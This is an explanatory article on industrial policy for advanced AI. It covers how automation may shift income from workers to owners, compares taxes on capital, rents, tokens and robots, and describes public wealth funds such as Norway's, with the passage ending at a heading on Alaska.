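# Industrial policy for advanced AI: how governments and firms might share its gains

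## What the gains from advanced AI are, and who would receive them without new policy

Industrial policy is government action to shape which industries grow, how, and on what terms. Governments have mostly used it for industries such as steel, shipbuilding and semiconductors. In the debate about advanced AI, the term also covers who gets the income AI produces. AI systems that can do much of the work people now do for pay may shift income from workers to the owners of AI companies, chips and data centres. Governments, economists and AI companies have proposed ways to spread that income, including taxes, public investment funds, transfers of company shares, income support and voluntary pledges. Most of the current debate is American and dates from 2026.

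On 6 April 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. Goldman reported in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) that OpenAI's global affairs team wrote the 13-page document with Washington policymakers in mind. It is a discussion paper that commits neither Congress nor OpenAI to anything. On the web page that announced it, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI called the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

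The case for acting is largely historical. OpenAI argues, in a passage Gardels quotes in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, that markets on their own usually raise living standards, but that it took the labour protections, safety standards and public schooling of the Progressive Era and the New Deal to spread the gains from electricity and mass production. The company thinks superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the smartest people, would need a more ambitious response. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also made the New Deal comparison, while one critic called the company's paper cover for "regulatory nihilism".

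OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, a newsletter issue published the same day, sorts the company's proposals into two groups. Eleven concern the economy. They would give workers a formal say in how employers use AI, treat access to AI as essential infrastructure, shift taxation towards capital, create a Public Wealth Fund with a stake for every citizen, and turn productivity gains into better benefits or shorter hours. Cash aid, training and wage insurance would expand automatically once disruption from AI passed a set threshold, and health cover and pensions would follow workers from job to job. The other nine concern safety and accountability. They include audits of the most capable models, plans for containing a dangerous system, a scheme for reporting AI failures to the authorities, and legal limits on governments' use of AI.

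OpenAI invited comments and offered research grants of up to $100,000, plus credits for using its models. By 9 June it had received more than 400 responses and closed the inbox. In August, OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) listed 14 projects that will share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits. Nine concern economic opportunity. The Tax Foundation, a Washington research group, will study how AI changes the balance between taxes on pay and taxes on profits, and the European Centre for International Political Economy will compare ways of broadening ownership, such as employee shares and social wealth funds. Semafor noted that the American recipients come from across the political spectrum.

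OpenAI's funding for the projects is small. Cash averages about $71,000 a project, and one team in Singapore will get $100,000, half of it in credits for OpenAI's products, according to The Straits Times' *NTU team’s AI tool among 14 projects worldwide funded by OpenAI*. At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI takes in revenue equal to the whole cash budget in about 13 minutes. The projects run for six months, and the teams will report in 2027.

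### How automation could move income from workers to owners

Economists divide a country's income into the labour share, which goes to workers as pay, and the capital share, which goes to owners as profit, interest and rent. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) cites a Bureau of Labor Statistics figure of 54.1% for the American labour share, which leaves owners about 46 cents of each dollar of income.

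Economic rent is profit above the return that investors need to keep their capital where it is. If they would leave $100 in a business for $8 a year and the business earns $20, $12 of that is rent, and it goes to the shareholders. Once buyers expect the $20 to last and still want an 8% return, the shares will trade at about $250 ($20 ÷ 0.08). Anyone who buys at that price earns an ordinary 8%. The earlier shareholders have collected the whole gain, so the timing of any public stake in an AI company matters a good deal.

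Automation changes how income is divided between workers and owners of capital. A firm assigns each of its tasks to a person or a machine, whichever costs less. When AI gets cheaper, the firm automates some tasks, and money it used to pay in wages goes to the owners of the software and hardware. Economists call this the displacement effect. Lower costs also let the firm produce more, which raises demand for the tasks that people still do. This is called the productivity effect.

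Whether the labour share falls depends on how readily firms can swap AI for people. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma): the percentage by which the ratio of AI to labour rises when AI becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour. In the standard formula,

spending on AI ÷ spending on wages = c × (wage ÷ price of AI)^(σ − 1),

where c is a constant. Take a firm that spends $20 on AI for every $80 on wages, and let the price of AI halve relative to wages. With σ at 1.5 the firm uses 2.8 times as much AI per worker, at half the price, so its AI spending grows by 41% relative to its wage bill and labour's part of the total falls from 80% to 74%. With σ at 0.5 it uses only 1.4 times as much AI, spends relatively less on it than before, and labour's part rises to 85%. The dividing line is σ = 1.

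Average pay can rise while the labour share falls, because average pay equals output per worker multiplied by that share. Suppose AI raises output per worker by 20%, from a starting labour share of 54%. If the share falls to 48%, pay rises by about 7%. If it falls to 40%, pay drops by 11%. Pay is unchanged at a share of 45%. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) shows both outcomes in a single model. Automation raises output per worker at every elasticity of substitution, and it lowers the labour share when that elasticity is above 1. In the baseline calibration, wages still rise because output per worker grows proportionally more than the labour share falls. Wages fall in the extreme case where AI is a perfect substitute for a worker.

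*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) examines that extreme, defining transformative AI as AI that lets unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than people. The models it draws on predict that the labour share would then fall steeply as AI improves and gets cheaper to run. Pay would gradually stop being people's main source of income. This would easily lead to inequality, because earning power is spread across the population, with each person having only one brain, whereas people can accumulate capital, and a few hold most of it.

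According to Gardels, the top 10% in the United States own 93% of all equities. If $100 of extra dividends were divided among a hundred people in those proportions, ten would get $9.30 each and the other ninety about 8 cents each, a ratio of roughly 120 to one. Pay is also unequal, but far less so. Ownership of the newest AI fortunes is even more concentrated. The seven founders of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, together own about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the price of its November share sale, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

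### The case that labour stays scarce and valuable

People's work can gain value as machines improve, if a necessary step still requires a person. For example, a consultant who spends an hour drafting and an hour checking each report, and sells reports for $100 each, can finish four a day and earn $400. If AI drafts the reports for $10 each, she can check eight a day, and her checking time is what limits output. At the old price she would earn $720 after paying for the AI. The extra supply will push the price down, but she will still earn more than before as long as it stays above $60.

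If AI also does the checking, for another $10, anyone can produce a report for $20, so the price falls towards $20 and nobody needs her hours. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* distinguishes the same three cases (AI as a tool, full automation of some essential tasks, and full automation of all of them). People who disagree about the future of pay mostly disagree about which case the economy is heading for.

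Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that a decline in the labour share is more likely to raise wages than to lower them. They prove that, for any given amount of capital per worker, there is one labour share at which wages are highest. When the labour share is above that level, further automation raises wages because output grows proportionally more than the labour share falls. They estimate that the United States and eleven other industrialised countries are all above that level, and that the falling labour share accounted for 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

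The American wage data behind this result stop in 2019, before AI could draft a report or write much code, so applying the estimate to today's systems assumes that the next wave of automation will work like earlier ones. The proof also assumes a competitive economy with constant returns to scale. Such competition leaves no lasting rent, which is a large part of the income that proposals for sharing AI's gains would share. Even if Autor and Kausik are right about wages, the argument about ownership still holds, since pay can rise while most of the new income goes to the tenth of the population that holds the shares. They themselves expect the shift to cause serious social and political difficulties.

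The past rise in the capital share is also weak evidence for the pessimists, because automation may not have caused it. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites 2015 work by the economist Matthew Rognlie, who found that much of the measured rise came from housing and from markups, the margin by which firms price above cost. Productive capital such as machinery explained less of it.

### Four places where the gains can land

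"Capital" covers owners in very different positions. The gains can go to the developers that build the models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, to the owners of the chips and data centres that run them, or to firms that adopt AI and keep the savings. Some of the gains may instead go to consumers through lower prices.

Competition affects who receives the gains from AI. Suppose a translation bureau charges the public $10 a page, all of which goes to the translator. A developer then trains a model that can do the work. The developer buys $2 of computing for each page, which costs the owners of the chips and data centres $1 to provide. A page that used to take $10 of labour now takes $1 of real resources, leaving $9 to divide.

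| Situation | Price of the model, per page | Price to the public | Developer | Chip and data-centre owners | Bureau | Consumers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer, little competition among bureaus | $9.00 | $10.00 | $7.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0 |
| Rival developers offer similar models | $2.50 | $10.00 | $0.50 | $1.00 | $7.50 | $0 |
| Bureaus compete as well | $2.50 | $2.75 | $0.50 | $1.00 | $0.25 | $7.25 |
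| Chips run short and computing costs $4 | $4.50 | $4.75 | $0.50 | $3.00 | $0.25 | $5.25 |

An AI developer without rivals can charge a translation bureau almost as much as a human translator did. When a second developer offers a similar model, the price falls towards the cost of computing and the bureau keeps the difference. The public benefits only when bureaus compete by cutting their own prices. This competition does not affect chip owners, who gain at consumers' expense when computing is scarce.

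None of the columns includes the translator. The country gains the full $9 only if she finds other work that pays as well. If her next job pays $6 for the same time, the net gain is $5. If she finds nothing, the country is $1 worse off, because it now spends $1 on computing to do work she would otherwise have done, and her $10 has gone to other people.

Prices already show some of this movement. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* reported that OpenAI has cut the prices of its latest models to win market share. In October, OpenAI introduced a model for high-volume chores such as invoice processing at half the price of two others in its range, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Anthropic told investors that price reductions and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the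 second and third quarters. That is a little over 3% of its third-quarter sales, so developers are still some way from the third row of the table.

### Where things stood in late 2026

Judging by accounts for the autumn quarter, the clearest winner was Nvidia, which designs most of the processors used for AI. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion, $107.6 billion of it from data centres. Its net income was $65.3 billion and its gross margin 74.8%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Nvidia therefore spent about 25 cents making the product for each dollar of sales. Some of the rest pays for research, and rivals may in time compete some of it away, but a margin that size probably contains a good deal of economic rent.

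OpenAI's revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter to $10 billion in the third. Its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion over the same period, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). The adjusted loss per dollar of sales therefore fell from $1.50 to $1.09. The adjusted figure excludes pay in shares, which came to $2.6 billion according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in the Chinese financial news story *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026). Including that pay, the third-quarter loss was about $13.5 billion.

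In the third quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company blamed computing capacity bought at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. This is an example of the last row of the table. Excluding share-based pay and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity, Anthropic's adjusted margin was 15%, or about $2.5 billion. Most of its $23.3 billion net loss came from an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares.

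Anthropic's and OpenAI's sales are not quite comparable, since Anthropic counts everything its cloud partners sell for it and OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. Even so, Nvidia's profit for one quarter was more than twice their combined revenue. Much of Anthropic's future income is also already committed. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* put its spending commitments at $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, or about 13 years of sales at the third-quarter rate. A tax on AI developers' profits alone would have collected little from Anthropic or OpenAI in this quarter.

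Their shareholders did much better than those accounts suggest, because share prices reflect profits that investors expect years from now. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising a record $81.3 billion. It ended the day worth about $1.75 trillion, including employees' options and restricted shares, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*.

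Those values can also drop quickly. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* records a 6.4% fall in the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 on 5 November. Prospective buyers had valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October, but were discussing $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion after that fall. Investors had begun to doubt that the returns would justify the industry's spending and growing debts. Gulf News reported that the Nasdaq and the S&P 500 each closed down more than 2% on the day Anthropic listed.

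Evidence on jobs is thinner. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* describes the recent evidence as mixed on whether AI's displacement of workers shows up in national totals. Even a clear shortfall of office jobs against an earlier trend would not prove that AI caused it, since the size of the gap would depend on the choice of trend and employers stop hiring for many reasons.

Pay figures do not settle who receives the gains either. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* reports that productivity grew at an annual rate of 0.8% while real hourly pay fell by 0.5%. It concludes with moderate confidence that, on current evidence, AI is mostly helping people with their tasks and the financial gains are going to a narrow group, with little clear sign yet of a broad rise in labour income. Annualised figures like these vary considerably from quarter to quarter.

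## Taxes on capital, profits and automated work

Workers receive about 54% of American income, but taxes tied to employment supply roughly three quarters of federal revenue. Payroll taxes, which fund Social Security pensions and part of Medicare, bring in about a third of the total, and most of the individual income tax also comes from wages. Corporate tax supplies roughly a tenth. If AI shifts income from pay to profit, the share of income that the government taxes most dependably will shrink.

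When an employee pays 22% income tax on her last $100 of wages, the government collects $37.30: $22 in income tax and $15.30 in payroll taxes, half of which comes from her employer. If her employer replaces her with software that costs the same, bought from a developer that is losing money, the employer's profit doesn't change and the developer has no profit to tax. The government loses the whole $37.30, apart from whatever it recovers from the developer's suppliers. If the software is almost free, the employer keeps the $107.65 it used to spend on her wages and its share of payroll tax, and corporation tax at 21% brings in $22.61. Paying the rest out to shareholders in the top bracket would bring in another $20.24, for a total of $42.85, which is more than the government lost. It would not collect the $20.24 if the firm kept the money or the shareholders were pension funds.

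There is also a limit to what a tax on pay can raise. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, derive it as

maximum revenue ÷ output = s ÷ (1 + ε × s),

where s is the labour share and ε is the percentage by which people work more when take-home pay rises by 1%. With ε at 0.5 and today's labour share, the limit is about 43% of output. American taxes of every kind now take about 25%. Once the labour share fell below about 29%, no tax on pay could raise that much by itself, and at a labour share of 10% the limit would be under 10% of output.

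These are shares of output, which may grow, so a government could collect a smaller share of a much larger economy and still have more money than before. *Automation and Taxation* (2021) adds that firms that adopt robots still pay tax on profits, sales and the wages of their remaining staff. The danger to public finances is therefore greatest if jobs disappear quickly but growth arrives slowly, because spending on support would rise at the same time.

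### What OpenAI and Dario Amodei proposed

OpenAI called for tax changes because, it warned, AI could shrink the tax base that funds Social Security and Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario*, 2026). It proposed "higher taxes on capital gains at the top", more revenue from corporate income, possible "targeted measures on sustained AI-driven returns", and considering taxes on automated labour, according to Fortune (2026). It also proposed wage-linked incentives for firms that keep and train their workers, according to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*.

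In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of 10 June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, a large part of the workforce will need long-term income support. He says governments could finance it by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax. He also backs tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and says governments should readily accept the resulting inefficiency.

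Neither proposal sets a tax rate. OpenAI did not say what income counts as "the top", how long a return must last to be "sustained", or how a tax inspector would separate profit due to AI from other profit. Amodei did not say which companies are relevant. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) took him to mean AI companies, and Huamani's headline, *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (2026), went further. His words would also cover chipmakers, or a bank that replaces its call centre with AI.

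The choice of tax base matters more than the rate, because a higher corporation tax rate collects little from developers that are losing money, as OpenAI and Anthropic were in the third quarter. A 3% levy on revenue that quarter would have cost OpenAI $300 million and Anthropic $510 million, nearly doubling Anthropic's operating loss. At that pace, the two would pay about $3.2 billion a year, or roughly $9.50 for each person in the United States.

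### Capital gains and corporate income

A capital gain is the rise in an asset's price between purchase and sale. The United States taxes it only when the owner sells, at a top rate of 23.8% for assets held longer than a year, compared with 37% for the highest wages. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) cites research finding that dividends and capital gains are taxed at lower effective rates than wages, both across OECD countries and worldwide.

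This tax reaches wealth that corporation tax misses. If Anthropic's founders sold their stake of nearly $150 billion, and almost all of it was gain, the federal government would collect about $36 billion. If they sell nothing, it collects nothing. Chicago Booth's *How to Fix the American Tax System* describes how rich Americans exploit this, following the tax scholar Ray Madoff. An owner borrows against shares to pay for whatever she wants, and a loan is not income. When she dies, her heirs receive the shares at their current market value for tax purposes, so they can sell enough to repay the loan without owing tax on the gain. (Estate tax may still apply.)

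Raising the rate alone makes this route more attractive. Closing it would mean taxing the gain at death or when the owner borrows, which OpenAI and Amodei do not discuss in what they write on capital gains. Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist who backed OpenAI early, wants to exempt everyone earning under $100,000 from federal income tax. He estimates that people earning more than $10 million a year pay 40% of all capital gains tax, according to another Fortune (2026) report, and he thinks this makes the exemption affordable. His plan would also make government revenue depend on when a small group chooses to sell, and on share prices, which can fall as fast as AI shares did this autumn.

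Corporation tax falls on revenue minus deductible costs. For AI developers, the important detail is that a company can set past losses against up to 80% of each later year's taxable profit. A developer that loses $40 billion while it grows and then earns $10 billion a year would pay 21% on only $2 billion in each of its first five profitable years. That comes to $420 million a year, or 4.2% of its profit. Multinationals can also cut their tax by booking profit in subsidiaries abroad. Shareholders bear the tax at first, though workers may later bear some of it if firms invest less.

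### A tax on rents only

Most economists would prefer to tax only economic rent and leave the normal return that investors require untaxed. The formula is

T = t × (profit − normal return × capital),

where T is the tax due and t is the rate. Take a firm with $100 billion of capital, $50 billion of revenue and $30 billion of costs, in a market where investors require 8%. Its profit is $20 billion, its rent is $20 billion − $8 billion = $12 billion, and at a rate of 50% it owes $6 billion. Investors keep $14 billion, a return of 14%, and have no reason to take their money elsewhere.

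A 12% tax on revenue would raise the same $6 billion from this firm, but it would affect less profitable firms very differently. The table shows two such firms with the same capital and sales as this one. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Firm | Costs | Profit | Rent tax | Return after rent tax | Revenue tax | Return after revenue tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly profitable | 30 | 20 | 6 | 14% | 6 | 14% |
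| Earning the normal return | 42 | 8 | 0 | 8% | 6 | 2% |
| Loss-making | 55 | −5 | 0, or a refund of 6.5 | −5%, or 1.5% | 6 | −11% |

The revenue tax takes three quarters of an ordinary firm's profit and more than doubles an unprofitable firm's loss. It therefore weighs most on a new developer trying to undercut the leader, and such competition passes AI's gains on to consumers. The tax's advantage is that revenue is hard to hide and arrives every quarter, while a rent tax may collect nothing for years.

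The refund matters because investment is risky. Suppose investors put $10 billion into each of ten developers. Nine earn nothing and the tenth earns $8 billion a year, so the investors get 8% on their $100 billion, which is the normal return. A 50% rent tax on the winner takes $3.6 billion a year and cuts their return to 4.4%. If the government also refunds $0.4 billion a year to each of the nine failures, the refunds total $3.6 billion and the group pays no net tax. Korinek and Lockwood consider this equal treatment of gains and losses necessary but hard to achieve, and voters would probably dislike seeing money go to failed AI companies.

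In practice a government can come close with a cash-flow tax. The firm deducts the full cost of an investment in the year it spends the money but cannot deduct interest. At a 50% rate, the government in effect pays half the cost of each project and takes half the proceeds. American law already lets firms write off most equipment at once, but they can usually deduct interest as well. Korinek and Lockwood point out that this combination can push the effective tax rate on debt-financed investment below zero, turning the tax into a subsidy.

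A rent tax on all companies would also avoid the problem in OpenAI's wording, because nobody would need to decide which profits came from AI. Firms would still look for ways to avoid the tax. Each extra $1 billion of capital that the firm above could claim would save it $40 million, giving it a reason to overstate the value of its assets. It could also pay the rent to its engineers as salary, which is deductible, although the engineers would then owe income tax.

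The cost falls on whoever owns the shares when investors learn of the tax. At an 8% return, the profitable firm is worth $250 billion before the tax and $175 billion after it ($14 billion ÷ 0.08). People who buy later pay the lower price, so they lose nothing from the tax. A rent tax introduced now would take money from people who bought shares at Anthropic's listing as well as from the founders.

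Land, radio spectrum and orbital slots for satellites also earn rent, because nobody can produce more of them when the price rises. A tax on these rents does not discourage investment, but the tax base is small. Trammell and Patel estimate that about 5% of world income goes to natural resources.

### A tax on AI usage

AI developers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word, and a token tax adds a levy to that charge. When a household pays for a chatbot, the levy works like a sales tax. When a company uses AI to make something else, the levy raises its production costs, and some companies will choose a more wasteful method to avoid it. Suppose a translation costs a bureau $9 with AI and $10 by hand. A 20% token tax raises the AI price to $10.80, so the bureau hires a translator, spends $1 more than it would have without the tax, and pays no token tax.

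This is why Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI services only at the point of final consumption and exempt business use, as European countries do with value-added tax. The United States has no federal value-added tax. The exemption would remove most of the tax base, since a lot of the spending on AI comes from companies. The government would have to collect the revenue when those companies sell to consumers, which amounts to an ordinary sales tax.

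A fixed charge per token would raise the price of cheap models by the largest percentage. A charge of $1 per million tokens would add 10% to the price of a model that costs $10 per million and triple the price of one that costs 50 cents. Companies could avoid the charge by running freely downloadable models on their own computers, where no sale takes place. If buyers cannot avoid it, they will probably bear most of the cost in a competitive market, because developers with thin margins have to pass it on.

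### A tax on automated labour

A robot tax is a levy on each machine or piece of software that does a person's job. Unlike a profit tax, it can change a firm's decision to automate, as *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) shows. If automating a task saves $10 in wages and costs $6, the firm gains $4. A 30% profit tax cuts the gain to $2.80, so the firm still automates. A $5 robot tax raises the cost to $11, so the firm keeps the worker. Anyone who wants to slow automation therefore needs a robot tax. In the paper's model, firms automate too much because each ignores the harm its layoffs do to others.

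Bill Gates revived the idea of a robot tax in 2017 as a way to replace the tax on lost wages. Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, reject that reason, since automation in their model raises output and total tax revenue. They find instead that a robot tax can help the government support people in routine jobs. The government can observe income but not occupation, so an engineer who chose to work a few hours a week would also benefit from any generous treatment of people on low pay. Robots widen the pay gap between engineers and routine workers, which makes that choice more tempting. A robot tax narrows the gap and lets the government be more generous to people on low pay.

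The best tax in their calculation is 5.1% in the decade starting in 2018, 2.2% in the next and 0.6% in the one after that. It then drops to zero, because workers who chose their occupation before automation sped up will have retired, and generous support for routine jobs would discourage younger people from learning other skills. The American tax system already imposed an effective 1.8% tax on robots after the 2017 reform, so the rate recommended for the decade starting in 2028 is barely higher.

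Costinot and Werning, in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, reach a similar figure by another method, using evidence on how robots affect the distribution of pay. MIT's *Should we tax robots?* gives their range as 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value. The tax on a $100,000 robot would be at most $3,700, too little to change most hiring decisions. Costinot and Werning also find that the best rate may fall as automation deepens and inequality grows.

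Both papers predate today's AI, and their results depend on what the machines replace. Rebelo and colleagues define robots as equipment that replaces routine workers and helps everyone else. AI models now do well-paid work such as writing software and drafting contracts. If AI cuts the pay of lawyers and programmers more than that of cleaners, it narrows the pay gap, and the same reasoning would count against taxing it. If it eventually does everyone's work better, there will be little pay left for a tax to protect. Korinek and Lockwood cite Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz's finding that taxes can steer inventors towards tools that help workers, but that this stops working once labour has lost most of its value.

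A robot tax is difficult to put into practice because robots are hard to define. A payroll program does work that clerks once did, and a company can buy automated work from a supplier abroad without owning any machine. South Korea, often described as the first country with a robot tax, only reduced a tax break for companies that bought automation equipment. The United States could do the same. *Automation and Taxation* reports research finding that the American tax system favours capital enough to make firms automate some jobs that machines do barely more cheaply than people.

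### Taxing consumption or taxing ownership

Korinek and Lockwood think a consumption tax should be the main replacement for taxes on pay. A steady 25% consumption tax is equivalent to a 20% tax on wages plus a single 20% levy on existing wealth. Under the consumption tax, someone with $1,000 in the bank can buy $800 of goods whether she spends the money now or in thirty years, so the tax does not discourage saving. By their rough estimate, replacing all American taxes would take a 37.5% consumption tax or a 31% personal income tax. They would pair the tax with an equal payment to everyone, which makes the system progressive.

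A consumption tax raises little from an owner who hardly spends. Someone with $10 billion who consumes $20 million a year would pay $7.5 million, less than a tenth of 1% of the fortune. The rest will be taxed if an heir spends it, but that may never happen. Korinek and Lockwood treat this as a later stage, in which AI systems or a few owners with little more they want to consume reinvest almost everything. They argue that governments should then tax the capital itself, much as a forester decides how much timber to cut each year. In the simplest version of their model, the right rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4% a year. It rises to about 11% if people are keener to consume some of a fast-growing economy's output now. Korinek and Lockwood disclose that Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, and say the company had no input into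 the analysis.

Trammell and Patel would tax ownership much sooner. Thomas Piketty argued that wealth concentrates over generations because rich people save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because additional machines needed additional workers, so accumulating capital pushed wages up and returns down. Once machines can do all the work, this would no longer happen, and share ownership, already highly concentrated, would become increasingly so. If one fortune grows at 6% a year and another at 4%, the first doubles relative to the second about every 36 years. They conclude that a global, highly progressive tax on capital or capital income would be essentially the only way to stop inequality becoming extreme.

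Trammell and Patel concede that this would slow growth, because a lower saving rate reduces the growth rate in an economy that grows by building more machines. They say this does not happen now. After criticism, they added in January 2026 that a flat consumption tax with equal payments to everyone would avoid this inefficiency. They still prefer to redistribute capital, because consumption taxes can even out spending while ownership keeps concentrating. Their disagreement with Korinek and Lockwood is therefore partly about aims. A consumption tax is enough if the worry is that most people will be unable to buy things, but it does little to stop a few families from owning the economy.

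Other replies dispute the forecast. *Dos Capital*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists the argument's assumptions, including a world stable enough for families to pass on wealth undisturbed. The economist Brian Albrecht, in Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), argues that labour's share could fall a long way without approaching zero. For it to approach zero, the return on the next machine must always exceed the return savers demand plus the machine's loss in value, however many machines there are. Because fast progress makes old equipment obsolete, he suggests that advanced AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year, which puts the required return at about 33%. Trammell and Patel themselves cite a 30% figure for graphics chips. If returns drop below the required level, accumulation stops with workers still earning something, and the question becomes how a capital tax affects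 them.

### Whether taxing capital stops investment

The common objection to all these taxes, that they stop investment, rests on several premises that are true of only some taxes.

Taxes on capital differ in how much they discourage new projects. If investors require an 8% return and profits are taxed at 50%, a project that would earn 20% still goes ahead because it leaves 10%, but one that would earn 12% leaves only 6% and never starts. A rent tax at the same rate, with proper refunds, applies only to returns above 8%, so the second project keeps 10% and both go ahead. A surprise levy on existing wealth does not affect new projects unless investors expect another, which they might after the first.

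Another premise is that people save less when returns fall. Albrecht's standard model makes a strong version of this assumption. Savers want a return of 3% to 5% a year after tax, and if they get less they spend their money instead, so the stock of capital shrinks until returns recover. He calls the model a reasonable benchmark but admits that its assumptions could fail. Some saving is clearly less sensitive to returns. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that about half of what people leave to their heirs is money they did not live long enough to spend. They favour taxing large inheritances because this should reduce saving by less than taxing savers while they are alive.

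The objection also depends on nobody replacing the missing investment. If the government spends the revenue on cash payments, total investment will probably fall, because the wealthy would have reinvested more of the money than the recipients will. If the government buys shares or builds power stations, the investment continues under a different owner. Investors can also move their money to countries with lower taxes, so governments have a reason to act together.

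The last premise is that the tax hurts workers more than its revenue helps them. In an economy where owners receive $46 of every $100 of income and workers receive $54, a 1% tax on capital income raises about 46 cents per $100. If savers insist on their old return after tax, firms must pay about 1% more for capital, and the extra 46 cents comes out of wages. Workers as a group then break even if the government gives them all the revenue. At higher tax rates they lose even then, because they have less equipment to work with. Paying every worker the same amount would still shift money from well-paid workers to badly paid ones.

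Albrecht argues that owners escape the tax under the same conditions that are behind Trammell and Patel's forecast, in which capital grows easily and can go anywhere. This is a strong argument against heavy taxes on ordinary returns while most people still live on their pay. It is much weaker against a tax on rents, which owners cannot escape by investing less. It also weakens as wages become a smaller part of people's income, because the tax can take from workers only what they still earn.

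## Public wealth funds and citizen dividends

A government can own some capital and collect the income from it, instead of taxing that income every year. A public wealth fund, also called a sovereign wealth fund, is a state-owned investment fund whose returns go to the public. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, describes the usual arrangement, in which professional investors run the fund as a government body and laws set how money comes in and when it can be withdrawn. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, traces the idea to Texas, which used the proceeds of land sales to pay for schools in the mid-nineteenth century.

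A fund works in four steps. The government puts in money or shares, and managers invest them. A spending rule limits how much can leave each year. The payout then goes either to the government's budget or to individuals. A regular, equal payment to each resident is a citizen dividend. From one year to the next,

fund next year = fund this year × (1 + return) + deposits − payout.

Whether the fund lasts depends on its spending rule. If a fund earns 7% a year and prices rise by 2.5%, its real return is about 4.5%. The government can spend 4.5% of the fund every year without reducing its purchasing power, even if no new money is added. If it spends 6%, the fund loses about 1.5% of its purchasing power a year and half of it in about 46 years.

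### Norway: a tax on oil profits and a 3% rule

Norway treats the oil and gas under its seabed as the property of society as a whole, and taxes the companies that extract them at 78%. Of every $100 of profit, ordinary company tax takes $22, and a special tax takes 71.8% of the remaining $78, or $56. Companies can deduct an investment from the profit subject to the special tax in the year they make it, and the state refunds the tax value of their losses, according to Norsk Petroleum's *Fundamental regulatory principles*. This is close to the cash-flow tax on rents that economists favour. Oil and gas is still Norway's largest industry by investment, which is decent evidence that a very high tax on rent need not drive companies away when the state shares their costs.

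The state also holds direct stakes in oil fields, paying its share of the costs and receiving the same share of the income, and it owns 67% of the oil company Equinor. Norsk Petroleum's *The government's revenues* (2025) estimates that the state will receive 521 billion kroner from petroleum in 2026, about 56% of it from taxes and 42% from ownership.

All of that money must by law go into the Government Pension Fund Global, which Norway set up in 1990. The fund held 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026), or about $2.35 trillion. Zuckerman, writing in August, put its value at more than $390,000 per Norwegian citizen. Net deposits of oil money since 1996 made up only about a quarter of the fund's value at the end of June, and investment returns about two thirds, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's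 *The investments* (2026). Most of the rest came from changes in the exchange rate.

Norway's fund invests entirely abroad, with about 72% of its money in shares. Nearly a third of those shares are in technology companies, so Norwegians already have a large investment in the AI boom.

Only Parliament can withdraw money from Norway's fund. Since 2001, withdrawals have had to follow the fund's expected real return over time, which the government estimated at 4% and then lowered to 3% in 2017 (Norwegian Ministry of Finance, *The Norwegian Fiscal Policy Framework*, 2022). The fund's actual real return has averaged 4.51% since 1998, so the rule has been cautious. After a large change in the fund's value, the government spreads the adjustment to withdrawals over several years.

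Norway's 2026 budget draws 579 billion kroner from the fund, about 2.8% of its value, according to Universal Asset Owners' *UAO Fiduciary*. That is about $11,000 per resident at September's exchange rate, but Norwegians don't receive it as a payment. It covers the gap between what the state spends and what it collects from the rest of the economy. *UAO Fiduciary* adds that the costs of an ageing population and the energy transition are putting pressure on the limit.

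### Alaska: a share of royalties and a yearly payment

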